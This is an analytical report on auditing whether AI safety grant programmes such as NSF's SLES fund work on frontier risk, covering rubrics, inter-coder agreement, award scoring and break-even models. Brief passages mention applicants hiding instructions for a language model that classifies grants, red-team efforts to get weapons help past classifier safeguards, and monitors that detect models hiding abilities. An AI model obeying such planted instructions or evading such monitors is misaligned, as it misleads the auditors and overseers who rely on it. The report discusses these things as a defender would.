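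To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase, the analysts would have needed to read about 400 of the 1,000 grants each year, or nearly 600 if half were not about AI. Their five-year average is more reliable than their trend. With 250 AI grants in the combined sample, the average's margin of error would be about 4 percentage points before accounting for award size.

An auditor with limited time should read every very large award and sample the rest. Otherwise, the estimate could be distorted by whether the sample happened to include a single $20 million centre.

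### Writing the relevance rubric

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction, a narrower concern than frontier risk. Its most useful question for an auditor is whether a safety technique will still work on more powerful systems. In the paper's example, a solution to a safety problem in today's self-driving cars could help with future AI if it generalises, but could create a false sense of security if it doesn't.

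They also considered how each direction might cause harm, and they expected researchers to pursue many of the directions for reasons unrelated to extinction. A grant can therefore match a topic on their list and still fund conventional work.

Five months later, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave ten existing fields "entirely subjective" scores out of 10. These are the scores for how much each field helps, and for how neglected Critch expected it to be in 2030:

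| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with conditions unlike the training data | 1 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 0 |
| Training several AI agents that interact | 2 | 0 |
| Theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 7 |
| Avoiding unintended side effects | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction between people and robots | 6 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 2 |
| Methods for combining many people's preferences | 7 | 4 |
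| Interpretability | 8 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 5 |

The first row matters most for SLES because many of its projects concern unfamiliar conditions. Critch gave the field in that row a low score for helpfulness because progress in it would mostly lead companies to deploy AI sooner, and because its researchers seldom think deeply about society and human values. He also gave it a low score for neglect because he expected companies to pay for the research themselves, since they need reliable products.

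Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, disagreed in a comment on the post. He considered a company that releases a product when its combined reliability and speed are good enough. If research makes reliability easier to achieve, he argued, the company will release a more reliable product, not just an earlier one. Critch replied that real deployment decisions depend mainly on reliability, so better methods mostly change the release date. Both were worried about catastrophe, so choosing coders who care about frontier risk won't guarantee agreement.

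Fairness scored 6 because Critch thinks that meeting today's demands for fair AI makes it easier for governments to demand other kinds of safety later. A rubric needs a rule on whether such indirect, political benefits count. Counting them could let almost any responsible AI project qualify, so the rubric below counts only direct technical effects.

The rubric classifies each project by the system it studies, the harm it addresses and whether its results are likely to carry over to frontier models. The last two columns show how much credit each level gets on a strict and a lenient reading.

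| Level | Description | Example | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, direct | Studies models of the same kind as frontier models, and could help people prevent or detect catastrophic harm | Testing whether an AI agent hides its abilities | 1 | 1 |
| 2, substantial | Studies such models but covers mostly lesser harms, or studies another system and tests whether the results carry over | A filter that blocks both insults and weapons advice | 0.5 | 1 |
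| 1, possible | Studies another system with a method that could carry over, but doesn't test this | A monitor that stops a robot arm before it hits someone | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, none | Helps only with another system or an unrelated harm | Repairing the software in one make of car | 0 | 0 |

The weights are arbitrary, and someone could argue for 0.3 instead of 0.5. The auditor should set them before anyone scores a grant, so that nobody can adjust them later to get a preferred answer.

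### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

The two coders should read the same text without knowing the applicants, the universities, the amounts or each other's scores. They should practise on about 20 grants from another programme, then revise any wording they interpret differently.

Raw agreement can be misleading when few grants are relevant, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

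κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders mark each of 11 grants as relevant or not. They both mark the same two grants relevant and the same seven not relevant, and each marks one other grant relevant that the other coder does not. They agree on 9 of the 11, or 0.818. Each coder marked 3 of the 11 relevant, so two coders who did this at random would agree on (3/11)² + (8/11)² = 0.603 of the grants on average. Kappa is therefore (0.818 − 0.603) / (1 − 0.603), or about 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

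Kappa is unstable with so few grants. If one coder changed a single answer so that both called the same three grants relevant, kappa would rise to 0.79. Auditors of small programmes should therefore test the rubric on at least 50 grants from elsewhere. If the rubric has four levels, they can use weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between levels 0 and 3 as worse than one between levels 2 and 3.

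Coders are likely to disagree about the Augusta and Nebraska project. Its researchers are developing a language for stating safety requirements and tools to check whether neural networks meet them, which suggests level 1. But the abstract is about collisions with cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and the tests will use small model cars, so a coder could defend a 0. The coders should first check whether one of them missed a fact. If they still disagree, a third reader can decide without seeing who gave which score.

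### Scoring the first SLES round

These scores come from a single reading of NSF's summaries, plus the abstract of the Augusta and Nebraska project. A real audit would need a second coder and the other full abstracts.

| Universities | Subject | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Theory of safeguards for generative AI | 3 | Aims to keep systems like ChatGPT from straying from their intended behaviour |
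| UCLA, Illinois | Checking and enforcing constraints on what AI generates | 2 | Concerns generative models, but the harms include bias and discrimination |
| Wisconsin | Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | General method |
| Princeton | Monitoring robots and intervening | 1 | A similar monitor might help contain AI agents |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) with safety guarantees | 1 | Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models |
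| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning from precise specifications | 1 | Same reason |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Balancing safety against learning in unknown surroundings | 1 | General method |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Helping autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes | 1 | General method |
| Nebraska, Augusta | Assessing the safety of autonomous systems | 1 | Checks neural networks, though on model cars |
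| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Safe learning in power systems | 0 | A blackout can be catastrophic, but this is not frontier AI |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | 0 | Wrong system |

The relevant share, R, is the fraction of money that goes to relevant work:

R = sum(money × relevance) / sum(money)

The drift share, 1 − R, measures drift only if frontier risk justified the whole budget. Otherwise, the auditor should compare R with the fraction of the budget that frontier risk justified.

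NSF's announcement doesn't give the amount of each award, but its call sets size limits. Three Synergy awards at the $1.5 million maximum and eight of the smaller Foundation awards at $800,000 would total exactly $10.9 million. With only two Synergy awards, NSF could have spent at most $10.2 million, which is too little.

Two of the three Synergy awards can be identified. The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, reported in December 2023 that the university's reinforcement learning project had received one. The other went to Arizona State's project, which runs for four years, a year longer than a Foundation award allowed. A companion article from the GRASP Lab lists the Pennsylvania and Berkeley project as a Foundation award. The ranges below assume that every award was at the maximum and that any of the remaining eight projects could have received the third Synergy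 award.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant money | $1.2–1.9 million | $5.1–5.8 million |
| Relevant share | 11–17% | 47–53% |
| Drift share | 83–89% | 47–53% |

The choice of rubric affects the result far more than the missing amounts do. Matching Open Philanthropy's share would have required about $2.7 million of relevant work, a quarter of $10.9 million. The first round fell short of that by $0.8 million to $1.5 million on the strict reading, but contained about twice the required amount on the lenient one.

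Most of the difference comes from the seven projects at level 1. If each were given 0.1 instead of 0.5, in line with Critch's score for research on unfamiliar conditions, the lenient relevant share would fall to 21–28 per cent, close to the quarter justified by frontier risk. Critch's scores date from 2020 and cover whole fields, so they are only a rough guide to individual projects.

The strict relevant share also depends heavily on the Harvard grant's score. Its title refers to a "near and long term" view of generative AI safety, but the summary doesn't mention catastrophe, so a strict coder might prefer level 2. If the award was $800,000, that change could lower the share from 11 to 7 per cent.

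A headline about the 83–89 per cent drift share would be alarming but unfair to NSF, which had never promised to spend most of the money on frontier risk. The better-supported conclusion is that whether Open Philanthropy's share went to its purpose depends mainly on whether methods for robots and vehicles will carry over to frontier models.

### Comparing with ordinary grants

A relevant share of 14 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing the share in the agency's ordinary AI funding. If 3 per cent of NSF's ordinary AI money goes to relevant work, an $11 million programme with a share of 14 per cent funds about $1.2 million more relevant work than the same money would have funded in ordinary AI grants. If the ordinary share is also 14 per cent, the programme funds no more relevant work than those grants would have.

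Nobody seems to have measured the ordinary figure. The Federation of American Scientists counted about 6 per cent of NSF's AI money as robustness and safety, which includes research on making AI more reliable in unfamiliar circumstances. Nearly all of the 11 SLES awards would count under that definition. The programme therefore concentrated money on work that fit its label, even if little of that work directly concerned frontier models.

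An auditor could rescore the AI grants in the Federation's public sample with the new rubric in a few days. But the sample ends in 2022, and ordinary grants have probably moved towards language models since then. A fair comparison with SLES therefore also needs grants from the same years, preferably from the same NSF divisions. Otherwise, the auditor might credit SLES with a change that was happening throughout computer science.

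### The second round and the published work

NSF held a second round in 2024. Pages from universities, researchers and a website for specialists in cyber-physical systems describe at least five awards that were not among the first 11:

- Lindemann (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, gives self-driving cars, warehouses and wildfire prevention as uses.
- CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* concerns two ways for autonomous systems to learn safely.
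- CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* concerns software for self-driving vehicles.
- University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* concerns robots that help older people stay at home.
- Deep-REAL's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle* concerns the safety of self-driving vehicles.

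None of these would score above level 1. They aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate the relevant share for the second round. The New Hampshire award was $1,499,417, just under the maximum, which makes it a little more plausible that the first-round awards were also close to their limits.

*Science of Safe AI* covers investigators from both rounds, most of whom had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The organisers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to add other perspectives. The investigators' backgrounds are the best evidence that SLES money went mainly to the established fields its required sections seemed to suit. They don't show why, because those fields may have submitted most of the proposals.

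An auditor can use the investigators' talks at the February 2025 workshop to check whether projects had changed direction since NSF chose them. NSF's summary of the Wisconsin project does not mention foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Li and Zhu (2025) began *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* with a driving system that classified an unknown object as a billboard with 95 per cent confidence. But one of their three lines of research was safety in foundation models, and they cited a new paper by Li's group on how models that handle both text and images perform on unfamiliar inputs.

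This project therefore either moved towards frontier risk or had always included work that NSF's summary left out. An auditor would need the full proposal to tell which. If the award was $800,000, raising the project to level 2 would add nearly four percentage points to the strict relevant share. That rating would be generous, since two of the project's three lines of research don't specifically concern foundation models.

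The Illinois and South Carolina project stayed close to its original subject. In *DeSimplex*, Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang (2025) described a system that hands control from a high-performance learning component to a more trustworthy backup when it approaches a safety limit. Their publications were mostly about robotics and 3D vision. In a University of Illinois article, Tucker expected the work to affect transport, space exploration, health care and power systems.

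The idea might still apply to frontier AI. Critch and Krueger include methods for shutting down a system or handing over control among the 29 directions they discuss. A developer could hand a task from a powerful AI agent to a weaker, more trusted one. But a robot has measurable limits, such as its distance from a wall. It is much harder to tell when an agent that writes software is approaching a dangerous limit. An experiment on that problem would be good evidence for the lenient score.

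Pennsylvania's reinforcement learning project is different. *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners* (Jayaraman, 2025) presented a way for robots to learn long tasks from illustrated instructions, but left safety constraints, stress testing and real robots to future work. The paper may be a necessary first step, because a robot can't follow a safety specification until it can follow specifications at all. But if the safety work never comes, the project will have drifted from both NSF's and Open Philanthropy's purposes.

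The Deep-REAL project at the University of Delaware shows why an auditor can't rely on award titles alone. Its papers include one on detecting tumours and explaining the evidence for the diagnosis. That seems unrelated to vehicles, but a general method for checking the reasons for a model's output could be useful for both. Researchers also often pool their grants, so a paper on a project's web page may have had little to do with SLES. Before counting a paper as an output, an auditor should look for the grant number in its acknowledgements.

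These four projects can't show how often SLES research moved, and the workshop took place long before most of the grants were due to end. An auditor should repeat the check about two years after the last grant ends, scoring each paper with the same rubric as the proposals. The auditor could then subtract the share of relevant proposals from the share of relevant papers, weighting both by award size. A negative result would suggest that the research drifted after selection, which better reviewers could not have prevented.

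### Using a language model to classify grants

A language model can read 5,000 abstracts in an afternoon, which would greatly reduce sampling error. But it may miss relevant grants. The climate aid researchers' model matched human coders on most projects but missed many in one important category. Relevant grants are also rare in a general AI portfolio, so overall accuracy can be misleading. If 50 of 1,000 grants are relevant, a model that rejects all 1,000 is 95 per cent accurate but finds none of the relevant ones.

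Auditors should therefore report how many relevant grants the model finds and how many others it flags by mistake. Suppose it finds 40 of the 50 relevant grants but also flags 5 per cent of the other 950, or about 48. It has flagged 88 grants, more than half of them wrongly, and the relevant share by number of grants appears to be 8.8 per cent instead of 5. If the auditor knows both error rates, a simple correction recovers the true share:

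true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here it is (0.088 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 0.05.

In practice, human coders have to estimate those rates, and a small random sample won't be enough. A sample of 200 grants would include only about 10 relevant ones. If the model found 8 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 45 to 97 per cent. It would be better for the coders to read all 88 flagged grants and a random sample of several hundred others. They should score the grants before seeing the model's answers, because people may defer to an explanation that sounds confident.

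The auditor should also use the same model and instructions for every year, or rescore the earlier years after changing either. Otherwise, a change in scoring might look like a trend in funding. Asking the model to quote the sentence it based each score on makes mistakes easier to find.

### Gaming and disagreement

Applicants who know the rubric can write for it. The simplest defence is to have coders first score only the methods section, where the team says which system it will test and what it will measure. Coders can then read the introduction, score the grant again and note whether the score rises. Many such rises in one programme would suggest relabelling.

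Some applicants might go further and hide instructions for a language model in their documents. Auditors can remove invisible text before classification, and human readers should check any grant with a surprisingly high score. Scoring the published papers protects better against both tactics.

The auditor should publish each grant's text, amount, two original scores, final score and reasons. A single figure for the relevant share would hide most of the uncertainty in the SLES example, so the auditor should also publish the strict and lenient results, and the results from each coder's scores alone. If those ranges overlap from one year to the next, the auditor shouldn't announce a trend.

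Researchers should see their entries before publication and have two weeks to correct factual errors, such as a missing experiment on a language model, but they shouldn't be able to negotiate the score. Politicians may use the list to cut grants, as officials did with Senator Cruz's, so auditors should word the lowest level carefully. "Does not address frontier risk, which was one of several reasons for this programme" is much harder than "not relevant" to mistake for a judgement that the research is worthless.

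## Deciding whether drift does harm

An audit can find that most of a programme's money went to conventional work without showing that anyone is worse off. Whether those grants are a harmful diversion or sensible insurance depends on how scarce research on frontier risk is and how much the conventional projects help make frontier models safer.

### Scarce work and inflated totals

Suppose seven teams are ready to test whether frontier models hide dangerous abilities, and each needs $1.4 million. A $10 million programme could pay for all of them. If it pays for one and spends the rest on robotics, the drift does harm even if the robotics research is good. The other six tests don't happen, and developers may release the next generation of models before another funder steps in.

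Money seems to be short for some of this work. The UK's Alignment Project left 41 of its shortlisted proposals unfunded, though some were presumably weak. Müller and Spielkamp make the opposite complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that people worried about the far future receive "outsized resources". They write for AlgorithmWatch, a group that concentrates on AI's present and near-term effects. Their main figure, $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research, comes from a 2023 forum post, and they don't compare it with spending on present harms. Both complaints could be right, because a few well-connected teams may have plenty of money while most academics have little.

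Inflated totals can mislead other funders as well as legislators. If an agency reports $20 million in AI safety spending but only $3 million goes to work on frontier models, a foundation with $5 million to give may decide the field already has enough. Frontier research would then lose more from the foundation's decision than it gained from the agency. This can happen even if every project the agency funded was excellent.

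The label can also stop being useful. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke another community's concerns without changing their own methods or priorities. They were writing about AI ethics and AI safety researchers who share conferences, but grant applicants have a stronger motive to do this. Once applicants learn that a paragraph about advanced AI is enough to qualify, a funder can no longer use the "AI safety" label to find the work it wants.

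### Uncertainty, resilience and breadth

The case for a hedge starts with how little anyone knows about the size of frontier risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that estimates of AI risk are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Forecasters have neither records of many similar events, which insurers use to price car accidents, nor known rules from which to calculate the odds, as poker players do. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help to settle the question.

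Narayanan and Kapoor think "compromise is healthy" in research funding, and they want more studies of questions such as how criminals and terrorists actually use AI. They don't recommend compromise on every policy. Wide access to powerful models, for example, could prevent a dangerous concentration of power but make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recommends resilience as a general strategy, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever AI turns out to be like. It suggests AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. The screening would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. The paper concedes that governments' record on resilience is "underwhelming", so a research funder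 can't assume that someone else is paying for it.

This supports hedging with a narrower range of grants than it may seem to. Screening biological orders is useful under several views of the future, while stress tests for one company's driving software mostly help that company's customers. A funder who claims to be hedging should be able to say which future each kind of grant insures against.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a reason to count more conventional work as relevant to existential risk. In the usual "decisive" account, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, whereas in the "accumulative" account, smaller harms weaken institutions until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. In one scenario, manipulation, surveillance, job losses and distrust have left countries unable to cooperate when an AI-driven cyberattack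 blacks out parts of three continents. Kasirzadeh argues that such a collapse could be worse than those of past civilisations, which humanity survived, because today's societies depend on one another far more.

If this is right, research on disinformation or privacy could help prevent a catastrophe. But the scenario is hypothetical, and Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need ways to tell when accumulating damage becomes critical. The argument supports studies of how these harms compound better than it supports a routine bias audit of one hiring tool. Many of the harms come from ordinary AI systems, so they fall at least partly outside frontier risk. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual social damage but doubt that it would be existential. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophic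 ones.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defend an inclusive field on more practical grounds. They stress that existential risk still deserves study, but they think that tying AI safety too closely to it may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. They expect a broader field to attract more support and funding. These are good reasons to welcome roboticists to a safety conference, but weaker reasons to pay them with money given for work on frontier risk, unless the wider support also increases frontier research.

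Broad programmes can also train people who later move to other work. Nicholas Carlini was the lead author of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against inputs designed to fool a model. He now works at Anthropic and studies attacks on language models. One career can't show how many people make such a move. Evidence from medicine suggests that established scientists are expensive to redirect, though doctoral students may switch more easily.

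Finally, present harms matter in themselves. A small AI system that misreads a patient's scan can injure the patient as badly as a large one. Müller and Spielkamp object to calculations in which even a 1 per cent chance of affecting countless future generations outweighs any such injury. A funder that accepts their objection still owes donors an honest account of what their money paid for.

### A break-even model

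A simple model shows how much conventional work would have to help with frontier risk for a broad programme to beat a narrow one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that justifying experiments on present systems by catastrophic risk from future ones requires an extra premise, that the lessons will carry over, and that the plausibility of this premise varies from case to case. The model represents how well the lessons carry over with a transfer rate, t, which is the value of a dollar of conventional work for reducing frontier risk, as a fraction of the value of a dollar of directly relevant work.

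A broad programme of B dollars with a relevant share s beats a narrow programme of N dollars if:

B(s + (1 − s)t) > N

The break-even transfer rate is therefore:

t = (N/B − s) / (1 − s)

Suppose the broad programme has $20 million and spends a fifth of it, $4 million, on directly relevant work. The alternative is a narrow programme that spends all of its $5 million on such work. The broad programme breaks even if its other $16 million is worth as much as $1 million of direct work, or about 6 cents per dollar.

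These inputs are illustrative, but the budgets match the planned total for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) and Open Philanthropy's contribution. The table keeps the broad budget at $20 million and varies the other inputs.

| Relevant share of the broad programme | Narrow alternative of $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 47% | 74% |
| 10% | 17% | 44% | 72% |
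| 20% | 6% | 38% | 69% |
| 30% | 0% | 29% | 64% |

The amount a narrow programme could have raised matters most. If it could have raised only a quarter as much money, a modest transfer rate is enough to break even. If it could have raised three quarters as much, breaking even would require conventional work to be nearly as useful as direct work, which is hard to believe. N should also include anything the agency would have spent on frontier risk anyway. Adding $1.5 million to N would raise the break-even rate in the main example from 6 to 16 per cent.

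On the strict reading, 11 to 17 per cent of the money in the first SLES round was relevant. With a $5 million alternative, the break-even rate would be about 10 to 16 per cent. Putting the lenient share into the formula would count the same transfer twice, because that share already gives half credit to projects whose methods might carry over.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for time. Suppose a safety method loses half its value for every three years it takes to reach frontier models. A method that takes nine years keeps an eighth of its value, so a transfer rate of 40 per cent is effectively 5 per cent, just below break-even in the main example.

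The break-even calculation also does not account for crowding out. If the broad programme's large total leads another funder to cut $1 million from frontier research, the break-even rate doubles to 12.5 per cent. Conventional projects might also hire engineers who would otherwise have worked on frontier models.

Research can have a negative transfer rate if it gives false reassurance and so raises frontier risk. For example, a developer might release an AI agent early because a monitor worked well on robots, then discover that the monitor misses the agent's most dangerous failures.

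Conventional work also has value apart from any benefit to frontier safety, and counting that value favours the broad programme. Suppose a public agency values each conventional dollar at a tenth of a frontier dollar because it makes hospitals and courts safer. The broad programme in the main example is then worth $5.6 million, more than the alternative, even with a transfer rate of zero. An agency with a broad mandate should count this value, but a donor who raised money only for frontier risk should not.

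Spending that breaks even on average can still fail completely. Suppose the $16 million is divided into 20 independent projects of $800,000, each with a 6.25 per cent chance of being as useful as direct research and otherwise no help. On average the spending breaks even, but there is a 28 per cent chance that none of the projects helps. Narrow programmes can fail too, so a funder should compare the range of outcomes for both broad and narrow programmes.

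### Does conventional work carry over?

Research on image classifiers is a good test of whether drift does harm, because it was well established before language models became prominent and some of it has had a decade to prove useful. How useful it has been varies greatly by type of work.

The evidence is weakest for defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. In the classic version, an attacker may change each pixel of a picture by only a few steps, perhaps 8 on a 255-step scale. That limit lets researchers search systematically for the worst attack, and sometimes prove that none will succeed. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

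They argue that language models make the problem harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attacker can type anything, "harmful" has no formal definition, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Developers have adapted some older ideas, such as training a model on known attacks, but nobody can formally measure the security of the resulting defences, so they lack the guarantees that made the image research rigorous.

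Rando and colleagues also consider two replies to their view: progress may be slower because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, and several imperfect defences together may be enough in practice. They accept that layered defences have protected users, but worry that complicated, secret systems are difficult to test. They think there may be progress in stopping typical attacks, but see very little in stopping the worst ones.

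Monitoring provides much better evidence of transfer. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes as a way to understand what the layers of an image classifier had learned. A probe is a very simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a larger model:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of internal numbers at one point in the text, w and b are values that the probe learns from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. The large model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

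*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses probes to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is clearly a frontier risk. A probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, where another probe works alongside a separate language model. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past it, nobody found a single method that consistently got highly detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

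The previous version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The best measure of what probes added is a comparison with a similar two-stage system without them, which cost eight times as much to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a Google team with adding probes to that company's deployed models too.

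A strict auditor in 2016 would probably have scored the original probe research low for relevance. Cunningham and colleagues built on it in a system ten years later, but they also drew on later research and had to change the training so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged. The 2016 work deserves some of the credit for that system, but nobody can say exactly how much.

Out-of-distribution detection, which spots inputs unlike those a model normally sees, falls between these two cases. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector only on acceptable prompts and flags anything that differs too much from them. The detector achieved leading results on 18 benchmarks, with up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialised safety models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies the same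 idea to alignment failures.

This is evidence that the idea works on language models, but not that a developer relies on it to protect a frontier model. Some of Ganguly and colleagues' benchmarks concern hate speech and other lesser harms. Also, whether a request looks unusual doesn't reliably show whether it is dangerous.

Safe reinforcement learning matters most for SLES, which funded several projects on it, and is the hardest area to judge. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that most of the studies they reviewed tested their methods in simulation. Many of the robotics methods aim to keep a learner within proven safety limits. Training with human feedback grew out of reinforcement learning, but it teaches a model what people prefer and doesn't enforce such limits. An estimate for SLES should treat the transfer rate of its safe reinforcement learning projects as unknown, not zero.

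These cases suggest that general tools carry over better than guarantees for a particular kind of system. They don't show how often older work carries over on average, because engineers who build a safeguard cite the older ideas that worked and have no reason to list the ones that didn't. A fairer test would take a random sample of 200 robustness and monitoring papers from about 2016 and count how many contributed to a safeguard on a frontier model. Even that might not settle the question. If 10 of the 200 had contributed, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 9 per cent, a range that includes the break-even rate in the main example.

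### Accept, relabel, ring-fence or redirect

A funder who finds drift has four reasonable responses, and can combine some of them.

| Response | When it fits | What to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The programme passes break-even even with a pessimistic transfer rate | Publish the intended mix and check it after each round | A funder can use "hedging" to excuse any result |
| Relabel | The work is worthwhile, but the total overstates spending on frontier risk | Report direct, possibly transferable and other work separately | A smaller headline figure may cost support |
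| Ring-fence | The programme needs broad backing, but direct work falls short of what frontier risk justified | Reserve a sum with its own scope and reviewers | The reserved sum may become a ceiling |
| Redirect | Strong frontier proposals lack money, and the conventional work is unlikely to transfer or has other funders | Honour existing grants and narrow the next call | The programme may lose its other backers |

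The funder should choose a transfer rate before calculating the break-even rate, to avoid picking a convenient number. Two people who disagree about frontier risk could each write down a low, middle and high estimate for every type of project in the portfolio. Accepting the drift is easy to defend if the programme passes on both people's low estimates, but if it passes only on one person's high estimate, the claim that it is a hedge rests mostly on hope.

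Accurate relabelling is worth doing whatever the estimates show, because it takes little work and fixes the misleading totals. An agency could report "$4 million on frontier models, $10 million on methods that may carry over and $6 million on other safety research" instead of "$20 million on AI safety". It should also correct earlier totals, or the change will look like a funding cut.

If the broad programme ring-fences as much for direct work as the narrow one would have spent, it does at least as well as the narrow one even if the transfer rate is zero. In the main example, this requires raising the amount for direct work from $4 million to $5 million. The funder then doesn't have to settle the argument about transfer, provided that the conventional work does no harm and doesn't displace frontier research elsewhere.

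Ring-fencing and relabelling would be the best combination for a programme like SLES. Even on the strict reading, one or two more awards on frontier models could have closed the first round's shortfall.

Redirecting a whole programme requires stronger evidence, including evidence that there are enough good proposals to spend the money on. Funding weak proposals on the right subject would meet the target for relevance but do little to reduce the risk.
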